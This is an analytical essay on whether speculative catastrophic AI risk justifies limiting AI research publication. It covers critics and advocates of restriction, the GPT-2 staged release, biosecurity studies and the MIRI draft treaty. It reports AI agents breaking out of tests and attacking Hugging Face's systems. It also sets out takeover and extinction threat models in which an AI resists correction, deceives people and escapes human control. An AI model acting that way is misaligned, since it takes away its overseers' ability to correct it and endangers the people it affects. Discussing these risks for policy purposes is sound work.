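# Is catastrophic AI risk too speculative to justify restricting scientific publication?

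## The argument and the people who dispute it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is more open than research in most fields with military and commercial value. Researchers usually post their papers online as free preprints before peer review. They often publish their code too, and some companies let anyone download their finished models. Some scientists, executives and officials now want to limit this openness because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Others reply that no such catastrophe has happened and that the warnings are too speculative to justify keeping scientific work from the public.

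AI researchers publish openly for practical reasons. An AI experiment runs on a computer, so a reader who has the code can repeat it, and results become outdated faster than journals can review them. In 2001 about forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned to support a rival that was free to read. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 preprint, and their competitors built on it freely. Some developers extended this openness from papers to products by offering models for download. Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta when it released its Llama models, saw outside developers start working with this "digital construction kit", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The leading American companies nevertheless keep their best models on their own servers and sell access, while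 many Chinese developers offer theirs for download.

*Beyond the binary*, a report on model release by the think tank CFG, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. **Open weights** are parameters released so that anyone can download, run and change the model. **Frontier research** is work on the most capable current AI systems, or on methods that would extend them. **Dual-use research** has results that can serve harmful ends as well as beneficial ones. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help attackers exploit them or help defenders fix them. A **catastrophic risk** is the chance of mass death, a lasting collapse of essential systems, or human extinction.

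A risk is **speculative** when the claim for it rests mainly on argument or forecast, with little or no direct observation behind it. A speculative claim can still be true, and a disaster nobody has observed is not necessarily speculative. For example, nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to large ones. The dispute over AI is partly about whether anyone can make a similar extrapolation for a machine that does not exist yet.

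### The case against restriction

The critics' case has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Claims that AI will cause a catastrophe rest on conjecture.
2. Restrictions on research and publication do certain harm, and do it now.
3. Whoever wants to restrict a freedom carries the burden of proof.
4. Therefore governments should regulate the uses of AI and the products that companies sell, and leave research and publication alone.

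Professional researchers of catastrophic risk accept much of the premise that catastrophic AI risk is conjecture. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found little empirical evidence for assessing the risk, so experts often rely on their best guesses. Lohn wrote in May 2026, before that summer's incidents in which AI agents broke out of their tests, and how much those incidents change the finding is debatable. Many speakers also shift between two meanings of "conjecture", that the probability of catastrophe is low and that nobody knows what the probability is.

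The premise about the burden of proof comes from political philosophy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, state it in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), where they write that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a limit on open releases of AI models. People who stand to gain from those models would have to give them up because of a speculative future risk, and a government that demanded this would owe them an explanation.

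Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. They give a reason to leave research alone until somebody meets the burden of proof, but to show that regulating uses would be enough, a critic must also show that the authorities can catch the harm at the point of use. This is plausible when a hospital or a bank buys an AI product, but much less plausible when a stranger has downloaded the weights and runs them at home. LeCun has offered a comparison that might support this further premise. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. People on the other side of the dispute like the comparison too, because aviation regulators approve an aircraft before it carries passengers.

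### The case for acting before proof

Advocates of restriction start from the size of the harm and not from its probability.

1. An AI catastrophe would be severe on a scale that ordinary regulation never has to consider.
2. Neither the catastrophe nor the release that led to it could be undone.
3. Conclusive evidence may arrive only with the harm, so that waiting for proof means acting too late.
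4. Therefore governments may restrict dangerous work before proof, and developers should have to show that what they build is safe.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but called the severity of the risks extraordinary. The source usually cited on irreversibility is the testimony that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave to a US Senate committee in July 2023. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, revoke a user's access and change what the model is willing to do. Amodei told the senators that once the weights are public, the maker has no control over the model. *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, quotes the passage. His description of how downloads work seems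 accurate, though it applies equally to harmless models.

The point about waiting is called the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restriction, acknowledge the dilemma in the opening lines of their essay but deny that it settles anything. Governments spend little on the threat of alien invasion, which would also be severe, irreversible and impossible to prove in advance. The argument from severity needs a minimum level of plausibility, or it turns into Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes any probability, however small, decisive. Versions of the precautionary principle, the family of rules for acting on serious threats before proof, differ largely in where they set that minimum.

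The argument has another gap, which matters especially to journal editors. Even if AI could end civilisation, that would justify withholding a particular paper or model only if releasing it would make the disaster more likely or bring it about sooner.

Both sides argue from the same uncertainty. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have its members refrain from certain activities "due to the uncertainty" about when further progress would produce a machine beyond human control. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such uncertainty as a reason for the state not to intervene. In a 2024 essay, they also predict that restrictions on AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can forecast the danger, nobody can be confident about the effect of restrictions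 either. The reply seems right, and it leaves the two sides disagreeing mainly about who bears the burden of proof, which more data on AI would be of limited help in settling.

### Critics who deny the danger, and critics who do not

The people who oppose restriction hold quite different views, though newspapers tend to group them together. A witness who quotes one of them in support of another will mislead a committee.

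LeCun denies the danger. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced models and compared the measure to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. Days later he made his case again in a keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in New York. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript of the keynote in *On the importance of Open Source AI*.

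Most of the New York speech is about power. LeCun said that people will soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and that culture, democracy and human rights will suffer if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them. He proposed an open model that countries would train together without handing over their data. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward*, reported that delegates from Morocco, Sierra Leone and Jamaica agreed with him about openness. LeCun turned only towards the end to the fear that bad actors will use AI for hacking or biological weapons. He described these dangers as "very widely overstated", compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century, and called the attitude behind them "medieval obscurantism".

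The comparison works well for papers. A paper, like a printed book, informs people who must then act for themselves, and the censors of early modern Europe did suppress a great deal of knowledge for the sake of control. The comparison is weaker for models, because a model can carry out a task as well as describe it. It also assumes an answer to the disputed question, which is whether some releases are dangerous enough to justify the harm that censorship does. On that question, the speech contains an assertion but no figures. LeCun also said that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, but can invent a little in mathematics and coding. That exception fits poorly with his conclusion, because hacking requires coding skill.

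LeCun did not change his view after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He blamed leaky and "horribly designed" containment, and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. The statistician and machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan holds a similar view. In an interview with Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he would not call superintelligence an absurd idea, but he described it as a science-fiction term that is harmless as a private topic and very harmful as the dominant public one.

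LeCun's favourite precedent is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2019, when Amodei was its vice-president of research. OpenAI at first released only a reduced version, for fear that people would flood the internet with fake news. According to 观察者网, Cornell researchers later tested how credible readers found the output, on a scale of ten. The 774-million-parameter version, public since August of that year, scored 6.72, and the full version, about twice the size, scored 6.91, so the last stage of withholding achieved almost nothing. LeCun's criticism is fair, but GPT-2 could do little more than write a passable news story. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, reported that LeCun went further in a November 2026 post, claiming that Amodei has been "hyping the dangers" ever since in order to have open models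 outlawed. That accusation concerns Amodei's motive, and his warnings could be correct even if they are self-serving.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the evidence for catastrophic AI risk cannot justify restriction, though they do not deny the danger. They say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by extrapolating from similar past events, by deducing the answer from a reliable model of the world, or by asking the sceptic to trust a personal judgement. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no reliable model, so only personal judgement remains, and judgements vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%.

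A good forecasting record does little to show that someone's estimates of rare disasters are reliable, because a habit of exaggerating such risks is undetectable in practice. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of the two was better.

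Kapoor and Narayanan have since set out what they would accept. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and warned that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make matters much worse if it never came. A sequel that the Institute published in May 2026, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, grants that AI poses risks of misuse and does not rule out precaution. It requires stronger justification for measures the more they anticipate harms that nobody has demonstrated, burden people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypass the ordinary process of government. Kapoor and Narayanan think limits on access may help for a short while, but open models trail the best closed ones by only months. They think a state that tried to maintain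 the limits would soon be deciding which research people may share. They would rather improve the defences of hospitals, power grids and laboratories against any attacker, whatever tool the attacker uses.

Both have since made clear that they take AI seriously, and their recent work does not support the claim that there is nothing to worry about. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the comparison with ordinary technology "unless and until" the trend breaks, for example through AI that improves itself. He wants people to take that possibility seriously. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes frontier AI as transformative.

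Clément Delangue accepts the danger but thinks secrecy makes it worse. He runs Hugging Face, whose systems were attacked in July by OpenAI's agents, which took about 17,600 actions against them. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he told the UN Security Council in September, according to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026). When his staff turned to closed models for help, the models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked them, so they used Nvidia's version of a Chinese open model. Delangue also wants laboratories to disclose incidents and share full records of what their agents did. He has a commercial interest in openness, since his company hosts open models. A single episode cannot show that openness generally helps defenders more than attackers, but it does show that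 restrictions can block defenders when they urgently need help.

These critics would respond very differently if a careful trial showed that some model lets amateurs break into hospital networks. LeCun would have to concede part of his argument. Narayanan and Kapoor would have the sort of evidence they ask for, but would probably still want to repair the hospitals' networks first, while Delangue would want the hospitals to have the model.

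### What the advocates of restriction would restrict

The people who would act before proof are no more united, and they differ over what to limit. Bengio wants to regulate how AI systems are built and run. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy. His Security Council speech does not mention scientific papers, and he wants companies to report more about incidents than they do now. Forlini counts both Hinton and Bengio among the deeply concerned. In October 2025 the two signed a public statement that would limit development rather than publication. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

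Opponents misstate Amodei's position more often than any other. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good so long as they lack dangerous capabilities. That condition leaves room for limits on models with dangerous capabilities, which fits his Senate testimony. He added that his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, a fear to which the release of weights is irrelevant. His later proposals are about training. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed with principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,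 lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the access of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally.

The draft treaty goes furthest. Its first article forbids the development of superintelligence and any activities that "materially advance" towards it, a phrase that could cover research, depending on how the treaty's other terms define it. By contrast, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the paper version of the CFG report, proposes a middle course in which developers release models in tiers, making each model more open as they demonstrate that it is safe. A legislator could support Bengio's licences, Amodei's speed limit and the tiers without restricting scientific papers, so a defence of free publication is mainly an objection to the treaty.

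Anyone judging a real case therefore has to ask what exactly the measure would restrict, how good the evidence of danger is, and how much danger this particular release would add to what people can already do. They then have to ask what would be lost by restricting publication, what rule to follow if the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and whether the restriction would work and be lawful.

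## Establish what would be restricted

A rule that "restricts publication" may ask authors to wait a few months before posting a paper, or threaten them with prison for doing the research at all. People on both sides of the debate use the same phrase for both, although the case against threatening prison is much stronger than the case against a delay. The possible measures can be ordered so that each one generally withholds more from the public or leaves the researcher less choice than the one before.

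| Measure | Who usually decides | What outsiders still get |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary delay | The authors or their employer | Everything, but later |
| Withholding one detail | The authors, sometimes with an editor | The finding and most of the method |
| Managed access to data | The authors, a journal and a custodian | The paper, and the data after vetting |
| Withholding a model | The developer | A description, and sometimes supervised use |
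| Review before publication | An employer, a funder or a state | Whatever the reviewers clear |
| Ban on the research | A state or a group of states | Nothing, since nobody may do the work |

The critics' two main objections apply to different sets of restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state owes people a justification when it limits their freedom. That has force against state review or a state ban, but not against a laboratory's decision to delay its own paper, which limits nobody else's freedom. The other objection, that secrecy deprives science of knowledge, applies to every restriction, because colleagues lack the data whether the authors withheld it voluntarily or the state required them to.

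### GPT-2 and voluntary delay

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the abuses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and the automatic production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset, but published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model on the day of the announcement. GPT-2 is therefore a poor example of a suppressed paper, since OpenAI delayed only what others needed to use the full model without rebuilding it.

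OpenAI delayed the full model for nine months. It released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Meanwhile, four universities and institutes studied the larger versions under agreements that ruled out commercial use. OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could rebuild the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give people time to prepare.

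Many researchers objected. VentureBeat reported that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results, and the digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. Hugh Zhang of Stanford made the most careful case, in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He divided dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. He argued that society has to restrict access to the worst destructive technologies, but that publicity is the best defence against deceptive ones because they lose most of their power once everybody knows about them. He classed GPT-2 as deceptive, though he would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a date. His distinction worked well for a program that wrote prose, but it does not fit a model that can break into computers,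 because knowing that such a model exists does not protect a hospital's network.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They saw some talk of misusing it, mostly from people with little technical understanding, and no sign that anybody was writing the code to do so. They warned that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

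Max Weiss, a Harvard student, soon showed that the fear had some basis. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes his program, which sent 1,001 invented comments about a Medicaid proposal to a US government website. *Input* identifies the model he used as GPT-2. The fakes made up more than half of the 1,810 comments on the proposal before Weiss withdrew them. Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) reported that 108 people who had passed a test in spotting machine-written text then tried to tell the fake comments from real ones and were right 49% of the time. The staged release did not stop Weiss because he used publicly available methods.

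Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly years later and with much better models. He regretted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to support its warnings. He also suspected the delay had backfired, because other groups built and released similar models partly to prove OpenAI wrong. Solaiman and colleagues had noticed the same motive in 2019, when a group connected with Brown University published a model like GPT-2 partly to show that it could be done.

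In March 2025, OpenAI itself described its caution over the release as excessive and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, called this a rewriting of history, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He objected most to a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act". Brundage seems right about the history, since the 2019 announcement is about spam and fake news and doesn't mention a leap. It is harder to say whether the delay did any good. A lack of misuse could mean that the caution worked, but similar models from other groups were already public, so it is more likely that the danger was small. The delay also did little harm to science, since researchers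 had the paper throughout the nine months.

A delay can take several forms, and a release committee should say which one it has chosen. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, distinguishes between waiting for safeguards to exist, for a date fixed in advance, and for an event, such as another group nearing the same result. A fixed date gives critics the most assurance. Waiting for safeguards can go on indefinitely if nobody has defined what counts as a safeguard. A staged release also depends on security. In 2022 the company Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and somebody leaked the weights twelve days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

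### Withholding a detail or a dataset

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of the small American firm Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and three colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that they had set the firm's drug-discovery software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known nerve agents. The team made none of them, so the predictions remain untested. They published a warning but withheld the list of molecules.

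Leaving out the list of molecules did almost no harm to the paper's scientific value, since a reader could follow the whole argument without a single formula. The benefit is less clear, because the researchers acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, and other chemists have similar software. Withholding the list denied a shortcut to people who lacked the skill to repeat the work, but did little to hinder anyone who had it.

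**Managed access** gives a paper, dataset or model only to approved people, often under conditions. It suits cases where other researchers need the sensitive part. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI design tools to rewrite known harmful proteins on a computer, and that the screening software missed many of the rewritten versions. They told the software's makers before they published, and most of the makers improved their products. The paper is public, but a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. It checks who applicants are and what they want the material for before it releases any.

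Computer security researchers have long worked this way, telling a software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. The Partnership on AI doubted that AI researchers could do the same, because it is often unclear whom to tell. For example, nobody is responsible for fixing people's inability to spot fake video. The DNA study avoided that difficulty because a few identifiable suppliers could fix the problem. An editor considering a similar arrangement should therefore ask early on whether anyone could use the delay to fix the problem. Editors should also check their own rules, because the Partnership warns that a conference could reject a responsible paper if its policy requires all data to be public.

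The critics' objections are weakest here. No state compelled these researchers, the findings are published, and in the DNA case a qualified sceptic can apply for the data and check the claim. A custodian may still favour well-known institutions over an unknown scientist in a poor country, which is a reason to let applicants appeal.

### Withholding a model

Developers have begun to withhold whole models because of the danger they pose. CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026) summarises a TIME article about companies that restrict access to their most capable systems, including GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for biological research, and Claude Mythos, which Anthropic limited because of its skill at hacking. Outsiders lose more when a company withholds a model than when a chemist omits a list, because a model has thousands of uses unrelated to the danger.

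Yet whether to release a model is ordinarily a business decision. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported from the VivaTech fair on LeCun's account of Llama 2, in which Meta's leaders argued every week over whether to release the weights until Mark Zuckerberg decided to release them. Meta has since become much less open, and outside developers lost something as a result, but nobody supposes that this violated their academic freedom. A law forbidding Meta to release weights would be different, because it would take the decision away from a company that wanted to publish. A university laboratory would lose the same thing either way, but it would be owed a different justification for a law than for a company's own decision.

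### Review before publication

Employers already review papers before their staff publish them. In 2021 the Partnership on AI issued six recommendations on publishing AI research. It asked researchers to discuss the possible consequences of their work openly, leaders of research groups to consider those consequences earlier in a project, and conferences and journals to make them part of peer review, with a separate process for the riskiest papers. None of this requires secrecy, and the Partnership thinks that in most cases the responsible course is to publish as openly as possible.

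Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues would go further in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They want AI companies to set up boards of safety and security staff to judge the catastrophic risk of a paper or model before its release. They also propose private archives that record the date of each finding. Without such a record, a scientist who keeps a discovery quiet may lose the credit for it to somebody less careful.

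Government review can be advisory or compulsory. In December 2011, a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked *Nature* and *Science* to leave details out of two papers on how bird flu might spread between mammals, but it had no power to require this. The board changed its mind the following March, after the papers had been revised, and both journals published in full. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, US agencies can forbid an inventor to publish or use an invention, and over the decades they have issued hundreds of such orders on cryptography. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain facts about nuclear weapons are secret from the moment anybody discovers them, so a private researcher can create a state secret without meaning to.

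The critics' objection about burden of proof is strongest against compulsory review, because a scientist who disagrees with the reviewer faces a penalty. Compulsory review can also silence someone who has good reasons to publish and knows the subject better than the censor, which a voluntary delay cannot do.

### Bans on research

The draft treaty against superintelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley. Its eighth article leaves no doubt that the ban covers scientific research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification" of the treaty, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The category covers four kinds of work:

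- training methods that would greatly raise the ability of general-purpose systems, or greatly cut the computing power they need
- methods of training a model across scattered computers, outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must prohibit. The ban would also cover "teaching" and "publishing" the prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal. The drafters have narrowed their text since an earlier version, *Article VIII* from If Anyone Builds It, which has no such exemption and covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The current article lets the international body change the definitions, so the body could widen the restrictions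 again.

The drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think it unavoidable because limits on computing power fail unless governments also stop the research that weakens them. The treaty would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. But better algorithms have been cutting the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers could then train it without approval. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes a regime that governments could impose if they came to see frontier AI as unacceptably dangerous, includes a similar restriction for the same purpose.

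The reasoning shows that anyone who wants to halt superintelligence has to restrict algorithms as well as chips, but it does not show that superintelligence should be halted. The case for the research ban can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

The exemption for applications is also harder to apply than it looks. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer cut the operations needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at once, so the 2017 preprint that introduced it is a prime example of what they would prohibit. Yet "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer largely as a better way to translate between languages. An official reading it in 2017 would have had to guess whether it was an application or a step towards superintelligence.

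Enforcement would reach well beyond journals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that countries comply, including whistleblowers, review of papers before publication, monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors and sting operations. Penalties could plausibly include prison. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher, who helped draft the treaty, warns that without safeguards governments could misuse these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Publication might well be restricted first, since the treaty's notes suggest that domestic efforts "could start by focusing on the publication and funding of research".

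The critics' whole case applies to this draft, because the measure is coercive, stops researchers from producing knowledge, and rests on a danger that nobody has observed. Critics who want to show that speculation is a bad reason to restrict science should argue against this draft. If an advocate supports only delays or managed access, they should say plainly that it goes too far.

### Secrecy for safety and secrecy for profit

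Companies also withhold research to protect their business. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and that its researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Current and former staff told the newspaper that this was largely to protect the company's lead. According to French Tech Journal, talk of restricting publications was among LeCun's reasons for leaving Meta in 2025, along with pressure on his research group to serve short-term goals. Neither account suggests that fear of catastrophe was the main motive.

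The two motives are hard to separate because they often lead to the same policy. Wasil and colleagues note that Anthropic rarely published work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress, and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested that the field's open culture might have to end. Both explanations may be sincere, but both policies also keep useful ideas from competitors. One failure the Partnership on AI foresees is a company protecting its intellectual property under the guise of social responsibility.

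An outsider can still look for signs of whether a laboratory is withholding material because it fears misuse or because it fears competitors. If it fears misuse, it should be able to name the misuse, and it has a reason to share the material with people who work on defences, as OpenAI did with the larger versions of GPT-2. Fear of competitors gives it a reason to keep the material from the experts best able to use it. The length of an embargo is a poor guide, because a six-month delay can protect a lead or give defenders time to prepare.

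If the leading companies already keep their best methods secret, a law against publishing those methods would withhold less from the public than it would have in 2017. It would mainly burden universities and the companies that still publish, which are not usually the ones that advocates of restriction worry about most.

### Arguments aimed at the wrong measure

The most common mistake is to use an argument about papers against a rule on products. LeCun's comparison with the printing press is an example. At VivaTech, he argued against companies that want limits on open models by recalling that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted printing. A witness who uses this comparison should first have to show that a model, like a book, only informs people.

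Requiring a licence to sell or deploy a model leaves its makers free to publish how it works, though critics also describe such product rules as bans on science. But some product rules do restrict research. A cap on the size of training runs limits which experiments a laboratory may do, and a ban on open weights takes away models that outside scientists study. A legislator can test any such rule by asking what it would newly prohibit a university researcher from doing.

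Advocates of restriction make the opposite mistake when they cite a model's dangers as a reason to withhold a paper. Wasil and colleagues point out that nobody can take back published information, whereas a laboratory can still publish a finding it has withheld. They think this difference should count when the risks are very uncertain. The difference applies to papers as well as weights, but it applies to harmless papers too, and other scientists can never recover the time they could have spent building on a withheld result. A paper, unlike a model, cannot carry out a task, so evidence that a model is dangerous is not yet evidence against publishing the paper that describes it.

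## Grade the evidence behind the risk claim

A witness who tells a committee that AI is dangerous may mean that it helps criminals run scams, that it will help terrorists kill fifty people, or that it will end the human species. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advisers from more than thirty countries, describes the scams as well documented. Nobody has observed AI cause anything close to extinction, and the case that it will rests largely on argument. The committee should ask for one claim at a time and grade the evidence for each separately.

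A claim is a conjecture while it depends on plausible steps that nobody has checked. It gains support when people look for evidence against it where they would expect to find some if the claim were false, and find none. If somebody says that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a tester can refute the claim within days. The claim that a superintelligent machine would resist a shutdown is much harder to refute because no such machine exists, although experiments on present models can make the claim more or less plausible.

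Five kinds of evidence come up in these disputes, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive argument | Which assumptions would lead to disaster | Whether the assumptions are true | Treating a tidy argument as a finding |
| Expert survey | What a group of specialists believes | Whether they are right | Quoting the median as a measured risk |
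| Forecast | What careful people expect | The chance of an event unlike any they have predicted before | Dropping the conditions attached to the number |
| Laboratory test | What a system did in one setting | How often it would do so elsewhere | Taking a pass as proof of safety |
| Incident | That a harm can happen outside the laboratory | How likely a far larger harm is | Extrapolating freely from one case |

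The order is only rough because the grade also depends on the claim. An AI agent breaking into a company's servers is excellent evidence that agents can do this, but weak evidence that they will exterminate people.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

The best-known argument that AI could cause human extinction goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the modern version, which runs roughly as follows.

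1. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so its goals may differ from theirs.
2. Whatever its goals, it will pursue them better if it keeps running and gains resources, so it will resist correction.
3. An AI system that can improve itself will get better at improving itself, and may soon far surpass human intelligence.
4. People could not regain control of a system so much more capable than they are.

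David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the third step in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence, and that experience is evidence against it. Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Chipmakers, for example, need more than eighteen times as many researchers to double the density of a chip as they did in the early 1970s. The slowest part of a process also limits its speed, physics limits hardware, and a large increase in computing power may produce only a small increase in intelligence. Thorstad finds that the philosophers who defend the hypothesis, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom, mostly assume the growth they need to prove.

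Thorstad seems right that nobody has established the third step, but his objection does not refute it. Chip density kept doubling because the number of researchers grew as the work got harder, and AI systems that can do research might add researchers much faster than universities do. A slow rise in ability could also end badly, so even if all his claims are true, they are a reason to worry less about a sudden catastrophe but not to dismiss a gradual one.

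In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) tries to put a limit on the speed of discovery. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive. Its chance of a productive pick is therefore β + (1 − β)r. When productive hypotheses are very rare, the second term is close to zero, so a perfect agent (β = 1) is about ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1. When every hypothesis is productive, the two are equally fast. In Luuk's simulations, even the perfect agent needed 902 units of time to finish in a physical domain, where experiments are slow, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

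The ceiling follows from the assumption that intelligence helps an agent choose experiments but never makes an experiment quicker or unnecessary. Luuk grants that the protection is weak in purely digital domains. That is a large exception, because AI research takes place mostly on computers.

Luuk also lists six conditions that would together produce a sudden catastrophe, among them quick access to new knowledge and quick conversion of that knowledge into control. Six independent conditions with a probability of 80% each have only a 26% chance of all being met, which is why sceptics like such lists. But Luuk's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so a low combined probability would make only this route to catastrophe unlikely. The probabilities assigned to the conditions are also personal judgements. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises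 in a similar argument and arrived at a risk of about 5% by 2070. A year later he put the risk above 10%, with the same premises.

In a 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, examined how an AI system could kill every human being by nuclear war, disease or altering the climate. They thought nuclear war very unlikely to leave no survivors, but could not rule out extinction from engineered pathogens or the mass production of potent greenhouse gases. In each case, the system would need to aim for extinction and be able to control physical equipment, deceive people, and keep running after its human maintainers had died. The study gives no probability of extinction, but unlike Good's argument, it lists specific abilities for governments to watch for.

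### Surveys of researchers

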